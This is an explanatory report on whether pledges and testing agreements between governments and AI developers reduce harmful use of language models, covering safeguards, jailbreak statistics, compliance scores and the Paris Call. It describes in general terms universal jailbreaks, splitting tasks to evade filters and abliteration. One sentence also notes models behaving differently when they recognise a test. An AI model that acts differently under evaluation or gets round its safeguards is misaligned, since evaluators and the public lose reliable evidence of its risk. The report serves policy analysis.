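# Do agreements between governments and AI developers reduce harmful uses of language models?

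## What governments and AI developers agree to, and how it could reduce harm

Since 2023, governments have asked the companies that build large language models to help keep people from using them to do harm. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in answer to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most people want help with letters, homework or code, but the same model can also help the few who want to commit fraud, break into computers or make a weapon.

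Governments have responded with pledges, contracts and, in a few places, laws. Nearly all of these are agreements in the broad sense, meaning arrangements in which a developer (a company that trains and releases language models) makes a commitment to a government, such as a public pledge at a summit or a signed contract with a testing institute. Most agreements are voluntary, in that the law sets no penalty for breaking them. The European Union and China have put some of the same demands into binding rules.

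These agreements are meant to reduce harmful use, meaning a person's use of a model to injure, defraud, attack or abuse others. A developer can comply with an agreement, in the sense of doing what it agreed to do, without reducing harmful use. It may already have had the promised measure in place, or the people its model starts refusing may find the same help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, lists as open questions how far companies meet their voluntary commitments and how robust safeguards are in practice.

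### What developers promise

The most direct promise is to restrict the model's answers. Refusal training makes a model decline certain requests. A filter is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks or flags some of them. These measures, along with account monitoring and bans, make up a developer's safeguards. Such a promise prevents harm only if the developer installs the measure, somebody asks the model for help with a crime, the model or filter recognises the request and withholds the help, and the person then gives up or fails without it, which the developer does not control.

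Pre-release testing, in which a government body examines a model before the public can use it, prevents harm only if the testers find a dangerous ability or a weakness in the safeguards and the developer then fixes it or holds the model back. Companies have already done part of this themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But tests can miss a dangerous ability, because results before release do not reliably predict risk in real use, and models have become more likely to behave differently when they can distinguish a test from real use.

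Governments and developers can share information with each other. A developer may tell a government about suspicious users, new kinds of misuse or what its model can do. This prevents harm only if the developer notices the pattern, judges it serious enough to report, and reaches an agency with the power and staff to act in time. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, lists public reports on enforcement, reports on threats and work with the American and British testing institutes among its safety measures. Governments, in turn, hold classified intelligence that developers can't access. An agency can tell a company which attackers are interested in it or which technical knowledge is sensitive, and the company can use that to improve its filters or security.

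Promises of better security could reduce harm by preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Any thefts that better security prevents will not appear in statistics.

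Incident reporting covers events in which a model played a part in harm that occurred or nearly occurred. Reports come too late to help people already hurt, and they prevent further harm only if someone collects them, identifies what they have in common, and gets developers to fix the weakness before someone else exploits it.

Audits affect harmful use even less directly. An outside party checks whether the developer did what it promised. The prospect of a check gives the developer a reason to keep its promise, but the benefit depends on how well the promised measure works. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the most serious risks from their models, but Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether the companies follow them, partly because no standard audit exists.

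Testing, threat information and audits can reduce harm in large part by improving safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. How well these safeguards work therefore roughly limits what many of the other promises can achieve.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on raw text, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant and to refuse some requests.

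Developers begin with examples that pair a request with the answer they want, which for a harmful request is a polite refusal. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each word of the example answer. It does this by minimising the sum of −log *p* over the words, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word at that place. The method needs few refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic test prompts. People who deliberately try to get around the training will get unsafe responses more often than those test prompts did.

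In the next stage, preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. For harmful requests, the better answer is the refusal. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a second model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 such pairs, covering writing, instruction-following and safety. For the safety pairs, the developers tried both refusals written by people and refusals the model produced under a special instruction, and kept the model's own.

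Training of this kind produces two types of error, which *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines. Over-refusal is refusing a request that should be answered, and under-refusal is answering a request that should be refused. Because the same words appear in both kinds of request, a more cautious model tends to refuse more of both. A model that refused every request would refuse all the harmful ones but also all the harmless ones, so any rule that sets refusal rates, as China's does, has to account for both errors.

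OpenAI has since moved away from the plain choice between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method it used for GPT-5. The example answers now include a middle course, a general answer without the operational detail. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each answer earns a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is a score for helpfulness and *s* a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A plainly dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however useful it would have been. A safe but useless answer earns little. The model does best by giving as much help as the safety rules allow, or, where they allow none, by declining and suggesting something better. OpenAI compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. In the controlled version, with two otherwise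 matched models, the new method made answers safer where a request could serve good or bad ends, and about equally safe where the request was openly malicious.

If the safest model on ambiguous questions is one that often gives partial answers, then agreements that set safety commitments in terms of refusals are using the wrong measure.

### Filters and account monitoring

Refusal training relies on the same model that the user is trying to manipulate, while a filter adds a separate check. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described two filters, one for requests and one for answers. It trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to *Exstill* (2026), which collects the published figures, Anthropic tried 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (requests built to get past safeguards), and the share that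 succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

Running the filters added 23.7% to the cost of computing answers and raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On a popular service that handles millions of conversations, nearly all of them innocent, that increase would mean thousands of additional refusals. A company in a price war also has a strong reason to drop a safeguard that adds nearly a quarter to its computing bill, even if it has promised to keep it.

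The computing that classifiers need has since become a weaker reason not to use them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic first checks each exchange with a probe that reads signals from inside the model. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate small classifier, and the system averages the two scores. This arrangement was more robust than the small classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computing. It helped that the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so one can catch what the other misses. *Exstill* reports roughly 1% extra computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, and refusals of 0.05% of harmless queries over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

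Some checks are too slow to run before the user gets a reply. OpenAI has a model that reasons about whether an exchange breaks the company's policy, and smaller classifiers select what it reviews. This model sometimes runs only after the user has received the reply, which is too late to withhold it, but the check can still lead to action against the account.

Account monitoring tracks what a person does over time. It relies on usage rules that entitle the company to limit the person's requests or close the account. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the rules of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. The developers had disclosed far less about enforcement. Recently, monitoring has begun to affect how the model itself responds. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports training the model to refuse a wider range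 of requests from users the company has flagged as a possible high risk. OpenAI planned to limit initial access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers.

### Why safeguards leak

A request seldom reveals what the person wants to do with the answer. Yuan and colleagues gave an older OpenAI model, o3, two requests for the same hazardous information, one in neutral technical language and one worded a little more suspiciously. It answered the neutral one in full and refused the other, because it had learned in training to judge the asker's apparent intent, which the neutral wording didn't reveal. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), other models also switched between helping and refusing after small changes of wording. Their average scores didn't show this, since a model can look safe over a whole test while treating near-identical requests differently. A government that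 receives only an average refusal rate from a developer would therefore miss the inconsistency.

Many harmful projects consist largely of harmless parts. A fraudster needs a polite business letter, and an intruder needs to know how ordinary software works. Bengio and colleagues report that people can sometimes get harmful results despite current safeguards by splitting a task into smaller steps. Refusing every innocent-looking step would mean refusing many honest users. Monitoring helps when one company sees enough of the steps to recognise the whole project, which is one reason it is useful even where filters are good.

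A safeguard that blocks most attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and that each attempt is independent. Someone who tries once has a 5% chance of getting through, while someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the company closes the account after five tries, the chance is 23%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and developers fix the weaknesses they find, but the example shows why bans can matter as much as better filters.

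The best evidence on determined attackers comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, often together with their developers. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system they had tested, but that finding them had become much harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to get forbidden biological information from one leading system, and more than seven hours to get it from another released six months later. A novice would presumably need far longer. In February 2026, however, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

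Progress has also been uneven. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that protection was usually much weaker outside biology. Some malicious requests worked without a jailbreak. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, which depended instead on how much effort the developer had put into its defences. This is fairly good news for agreements, because a company can promise to make that effort.

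None of this holds for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, and that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own tests of recent open-weight models. A developer also cannot recall a model after discovering a problem, because other people will already have copies.

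The most promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The University of Oxford (2025) described a joint study with AISI in which researchers removed the 8–9% of training material that dealt with high-risk subjects and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models did as well as others on standard tasks and resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. Bengio and colleagues put the advantage over defences added after training at about tenfold. Later work on biological models has been less encouraging. In October 2026 AISI found such filtering effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but it may not withstand further training. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, similarly concludes that leaving out publicly available data slows or deters misusers but does not make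 misuse impossible.

### Estimating the effect of an agreement

Even a very good safeguard may prevent few incidents, because several other things have to go right. A simple formula helps to keep them apart:

fraction of incidents prevented = *c* × *k* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

Here *c* is the share of misuse that occurs on models the agreement covers. *k* is the share of promised measures that developers carry out and would not have taken without the agreement. *s* is the share of misuse attempts subject to those measures that the measures stop. *d* is the share of people stopped who then switch to another model or method.

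The factor *k* combines compliance with additionality, the part of a developer's conduct that would not have happened without the agreement. Companies have their own reasons to prevent misuse, including reputation, lawsuits and the wishes of business customers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 already described training the model to refuse requests for illicit advice. The developers in Klyman's survey had rules of use, although he notes that the American voluntary commitments did not require them to enforce any. If a company promises what it already does, compliance is complete but additionality is zero. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the agreement, so the nearest substitutes are its conduct before it signed, the conduct of similar companies that did not sign, and documents showing why it made a change.

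Displacement, *d*, occurs when someone who has been stopped from misusing a model turns to another model or method. An open-weight model is the obvious alternative, but a search engine, a forum or a human accomplice will serve some purposes. Displacement depends as much on the person as on the alternatives. A teenager acting on impulse may give up, while a criminal gang that makes its living from fraud will look for another option.

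An invented example shows how the factors combine. Say that 70% of misuse occurs on covered models, half of what the developers promised is both real and additional, the measures stop 60% of the attempts they meet, and half of the people stopped go elsewhere. Then

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.105,

or about a tenth. Of 1,000 incidents that would otherwise have happened, 700 involve covered models. Additional measures apply to 350 of them and stop 210, and 105 of those simply happen by another route.

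Because the factors multiply, the result can never be larger than the smallest of them. In the example, *k* and 1 − *d* limit it most. Perfect safeguards, with *s* = 1, would raise the result only from 0.105 to 0.175. If every promise were real and additional, or if users had no alternatives, it would double to 0.21. Research on filters and refusal training improves only *s*, so past a certain point a government would gain more by checking compliance, asking for things companies do not already do, or bringing in more developers. Bringing in more developers raises *c* and also lowers *d*, because it leaves users fewer alternatives.

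The formula is too simple in several ways. It uses a single value of *s*, but a developer may stop nearly all requests about pathogens and hardly any for fraudulent letters. It counts people who move to another model as getting the same help there, although a weaker model may help them less. It also leaves out deterrence, because people who never try because they expect a ban are not counted among the attempts. And an agreement can prevent harm without stopping any requests if a developer's warning reaches the police or a bank in time.

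Delaying misuse also has some value. AISI expects any given capability to become cheaper to build and eventually to be available without safeguards. It argues that strong protection on the best models still gives defenders an "adaptation buffer", a period in which they know what is coming and can prepare. By July 2026 that period looked short in cybersecurity, where AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones.

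The formula's most serious omission is rare catastrophes, because it counts a fake invoice and an engineered epidemic as one incident each. An agreement that did nothing about fraud but made one biological attack less likely would score close to zero, yet it might be worth more than all the others. An agreement could also cut incidents by a tenth without reducing the worst danger. The number of incidents is almost useless for judging protection against catastrophes, so one has to look at the quality of the safeguards instead.

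### Why incident counts are hard to read

Counting incidents before and after an agreement would be simpler than using the formula, but a rise in incidents does not show that the agreement failed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents, and the monthly number involving AI-generated content has risen considerably since 2021.

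At least 700 million people a week now use the leading AI systems, according to Bengio and colleagues, up from almost none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If the number of users doubles and incidents rise by half, incidents per user fall by a quarter. Dividing by the number of users only partly corrects for growth, because new users may differ from early ones and a single automated account can do the work of thousands of people.

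Detection also changes. When a developer reports closing more accounts, misuse may have increased or its monitoring may have improved. A new duty to report incidents will raise the count in its first year even if nothing else changes. Many incidents also never reach a database. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. A victim may not know that a language model wrote the message. Even when a model was certainly used, it may not have changed the outcome, since people wrote fraudulent letters before language models existed.

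The main difficulty in measuring what an agreement changed is the lack of a comparison group of similar developers who made no commitments. In May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed the same commitments in Seoul, while their models were improving and new laws were on the way. If incidents fell after that date, the cause could be the commitments, the better models or the coming laws. Incidents could also rise even if the commitments prevented some.

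Victim surveys avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on anyone filing a report. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Repeating such a survey every year with the same questions would show whether more people were being harmed. It would not show which developer's model had made the images, or whether that developer had promised a government to prevent this.

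## Public pledges: Washington 2023, Seoul 2024 and Paris 2026

The first large agreement between a government and AI developers was a public pledge, with no contract or system of inspection. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT was released, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

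### The eight White House commitments

Four of the commitments bear fairly directly on harmful use. Companies promised to red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it could do, with particular attention to hacking and to biological, chemical and radiological risks. They also promised to share information with governments and each other about dangerous abilities and attempts to get past safeguards, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses.

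The other four concern public trust more broadly. The companies promised to develop watermarks or other ways to trace AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society such as discrimination, and use AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The watermarking promise did not cover text, which is most of what a language model produces.

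None of the eight commitments requires a model to refuse anything, and the companies made no specific promise to act on what their tests found. A company could therefore test its model, find that it helps with weapons, publish the finding and release the model unchanged without breaking the wording of any commitment. Doing so would violate the spirit of the commitments, since the White House presented the testing as part of a duty to make products safe before release.

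The commitments also covered fewer models than the announcement suggested. In July 2023 they applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that only released weaker models had therefore promised very little about them. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most powerful model. This extended the commitments to smaller developers, but they still might not cover a cheaper, less capable model that a company released later.

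### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive check of whether the signers did what they promised. It scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the eight commitments, such as whether the company limits access to model weights to staff who need it.

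A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched these documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, whereas two people answering yes or no at random would agree on about half. Much of the disagreement arose because the pledge doesn't explain what "protecting children" involves. That makes it hard to decide whether a company is doing it, since blocking the generation of abuse images is a very different task from keeping young children off a chatbot.

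On average, Wang and colleagues found evidence for 52% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
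| Watermarking and tracing of audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. One of them, Palantir, has zero in the paper's summary but full marks in the detailed tables. Full marks would raise the average for weight security to 23% and the overall average by less than a point, so the discrepancy hardly affects the main result.

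Companies scored highest on promises that required little of them. Half of the 16 made no audio or image models, so the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking. Those marks were worth 4 of the 30 possible points, or 13 percentage points. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. They also each got a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety, because they had all joined a consortium that the American AI Safety Institute runs.

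Companies scored lower on the promises more closely related to misuse. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming for all the risks named in the pledge. Every signer had promised to work towards sharing information with the government, but only these two earned the point for it, through agreements that gave the American institute access to their models.

### What the scores can and cannot establish

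Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, which may understate what companies did. Companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent protection for its weights may have good reasons not to describe it, and would score the same zero as a company with none. The researchers accept this, but note that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

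The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its pledges. The researchers credited any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about companies' own claims to have kept the pledge. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty programme, but nothing it had published showed that the programme covered AI systems.

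Asking the companies directly produced similar results. On the first anniversary of the pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, reporting of weaknesses by outsiders, and public reporting. The replies are still the companies' own accounts, but they could include work the companies had not published.

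The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September 2023 signers 44.6%. Time under the pledge probably doesn't explain the gap, because the two groups signed only two months apart and both had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Six of the seven early signers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI safety, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average of the later group. Signing early therefore seems to have had no effect by itself. The companies that already worked most on safety, or had the most staff to write about it, probably signed first and scored highest. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the pledge better.

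Wang and colleagues did not compare the signers' conduct before and after the pledge, or with that of similar companies that never signed, so it remains almost entirely unclear whether the pledge changed what the signers did. None of the indicators measure whether a model refused a dangerous request or whether people suffered less fraud or violence.

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future pledges. Governments should write precise commitments that set a definite goal and state what evidence would show that a company has met it. They should fit commitments to each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to guard model weights. They should also make it possible for the public to check compliance, for example by having each company report after six months on what it did under each commitment. The company could also explain in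 this report what it would have done anyway, which would give outsiders some evidence of whether the pledge changed what the company did, though companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate the change.

Under the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

### Seoul and the company safety frameworks

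In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These commitments were fewer and more specific than the Washington pledges. Six of the signers were from outside North America: Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The other ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

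Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own rules for handling the most severe risks from its models. In it, the company sets thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and explains how it will test for them and what safeguards will keep the risk below them. If no safeguards are good enough, the company is to stop developing the model or not release it.

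In biology, for example, OpenAI's threshold is roughly the point at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The company tests each new model for this ability and, unless it can rule the ability out, must add stronger safeguards before release. The framework fills a gap in the White House commitments, which set no consequence for a bad test result.

This sequence has occurred in practice, as when several developers added safeguards in 2025 to prevent their models from helping with biological weapons. But the best-known examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published frameworks in 2023, the year before the Seoul summit. Google published its own a few days before the summit. The promise to have a framework therefore required nothing new of these three companies, although the Seoul commitments may have made it harder to abandon one.

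The deadline probably did matter for other companies. Naver published a framework later in 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Six companies are unlikely to have chosen the same month by chance. The timing is better evidence that a pledge changed companies' behaviour than anything in the White House scores, but it is only evidence that the pledge led them to publish a document.

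Some companies missed the deadline. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, including 10 of the 16 original signatories. The other six, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not on the list. No government penalised them, because the commitments gave none the power to do so. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and it applied to unspecified future models. The company said it would revise the draft within three months, but it missed that date and published a final version in August 2025.

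Even a complete framework leaves out most harmful use, because the companies wrote their frameworks for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so fraud against individual pensioners falls far below the threshold.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, but took about three weeks to publish a first, short safety document and longer to publish a fuller one. The signers argued that this broke Google's promise to be open about how it assesses risks and what part governments and other outsiders play in the assessment.

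Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the British AI Security Institute and other outside testers. In the spring, it had explained the missing document by saying the March version was experimental.

Both sides had reasonable arguments, because the Seoul commitments don't set a deadline for publishing a safety report. They also allow companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially valuable information. But calling the model "experimental" made no difference to the risk of misuse, because a person who wanted its help with a crime could ask for it in March, before outsiders could read anything about how Google had tested it. A rule requiring companies to publish the report on the day the public gets access would have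 prevented the dispute, and a signer could easily check whether it had complied.

### When companies rewrite their own rules

A company that writes its own framework can also change it. Some changes have loosened the rules and others have made them stricter, as when Google added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might reduce its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that people who are blocked from misusing one model will turn to another, which is true for some kinds of misuse. But this policy also means that the least careful developer can cause others to weaken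 their safeguards.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy. It had promised not to train or release a model before showing that its safeguards were sufficient. *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, a newsletter from the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, called this promise Anthropic's flagship commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. It also argued that existing tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not manage the strictest security measures alone.

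These reasons are serious, and they expose a problem that the Seoul commitments should have solved. If all the leading developers make the same promise, none of them has to fear losing the market to a rival by keeping it. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own compliance, so none can rely on the others to keep the promise. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would lose a company the most money, and that is also when the company has the strongest reason to revise it.

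### Why governments still use pledges

The strongest argument for public pledges is that they can be arranged quickly. Companies signed the White House pledge within months of ChatGPT's release, when Congress had passed no law on AI and nobody knew quite what one should contain. A pledge can also include companies from several countries without a treaty, as the Seoul one did.

Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about pledges, note that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and need not design everything to minimise legal risk. This flexibility matters because a good test can become useless in a year. A rule written in 2023 around the filters of the time would probably have become outdated.

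Shared pledges can also spread safety practices among developers. The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports to help its members implement safety frameworks, and in 2026 a developer without a framework has to explain why, which it did not in 2022. Some of these practices have since become law, and companies that had already adopted them voluntarily could hardly call them unworkable. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines for violations. The European Union has included similar duties in its code of practice.

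One argument against pledges is that they carry no penalties of their own. A company can sign and do nothing, do only the easy half, or describe its existing practice as compliance. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, so a plainly broken promise might bring legal trouble. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "work toward" something. Wang and colleagues also warn that a pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Legislators who believe the company is acting may put off a law that would have done more.

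Critics in France make a similar complaint about international declarations. CeSIA titled its newsletter about the 2026 summit in New Delhi *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). More than 80 countries sent delegations to the summit, and their final declaration consisted of seven themes, which they called chakras.

The evidence so far suggests that pledges work best when they require one specific thing by a set date. The clearest example is the six frameworks of February 2025. Pledges work worst when they require something costly that outsiders can't see, such as securing model weights. Governments have nevertheless kept asking for general promises. *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (Euronews, 2026) reports that American companies signed an accord in September 2026 that was only "morally binding".

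### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the next attempt at a public pledge on 9 November 2026, and around 50 participants joined by video. This produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French government presented as building on Seoul and other earlier efforts.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) as signers. The declaration remained open to others, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included Sakana AI. It is a little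 unclear whether the United Kingdom signed, because 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), an account of the prime minister's part in the meeting, does not mention a signature.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that neither the United States nor China signed the pledge, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign either, though both had signed in Washington and Seoul. Without them, the Paris Call covers a smaller share of the world's AI use, and people blocked by a safeguard on a signer's model have more models outside the pledge to try.

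Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the developer does. The second qualification weakens the promise more, because a developer that already allows some outside testing can comply in full without changing anything.

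Developers made a firmer promise on shutdown, which was to build mechanisms that can restrict, pause or stop any model within their control, including during training and internal use. A company could use these mechanisms if it discovered serious misuse of a model it runs itself, but they wouldn't work on copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. For those copies, the signers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards, including by abliteration (altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing), and make no promise about what to do.

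The wording on incident reporting is similarly weak. The signers say they are committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, but in the detailed passage they only recognise "the value of strengthening" existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Two signers could therefore disagree about whether they must report an attack that used their model.

Some of the governments' own promises are more concrete. They agreed to offer confidential channels for employees and others to report serious risks without retaliation. They and the other signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, researchers could compare safeguards across developers far more easily than Wang and colleagues could by searching company websites.

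According to Stanciuc, CeSIA complains that the declaration has no enforcement power and that the companies have accepted no shared limits on risk. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how effective they can be without the two countries that lead in AI.

The lack of deadlines may be the easiest fault to fix in the Paris Call, which sets no date for the common evaluation framework, the repository or the work on incident reporting. The Seoul commitments also had no penalties, but they set one deadline. A burst of publications followed it, and outsiders could name the companies that had missed it. The Paris declaration is open to new signatures, and its signers could still add deadlines.

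## Testing agreements with the American and British AI institutes

Well before the Paris Call of November 2026, several developers already allowed outside testing under agreements with two government bodies, Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026, but most documents about the agreements call it CAISI.

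Under these agreements, officials attack a model, tell the developer what they found, and can see whether the next version resists attacks better. These tests therefore give much better evidence than the public pledges do on whether an agreement can change a product.

### What the agreements allow

The first two American agreements date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding that give the institute access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The institute also planned to do research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

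Access after release is also useful, because developers keep changing the finished product, and its filters, tools and account checks may make it behave differently from the model alone.

Developers often give the testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers need a version that doesn't refuse to find out whether it can give accurate information about it. The unprotected version also helps them judge a jailbreak. The safeguards have failed if the protected model's answers under attack are nearly as accurate as the unprotected model's. An attacker who gets only vague or wrong answers has got past the refusal without getting much help.

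The newer American agreements also support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In these environments, a weapons expert can ask questions that contain secrets and compare the answers with what the government knows. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes.

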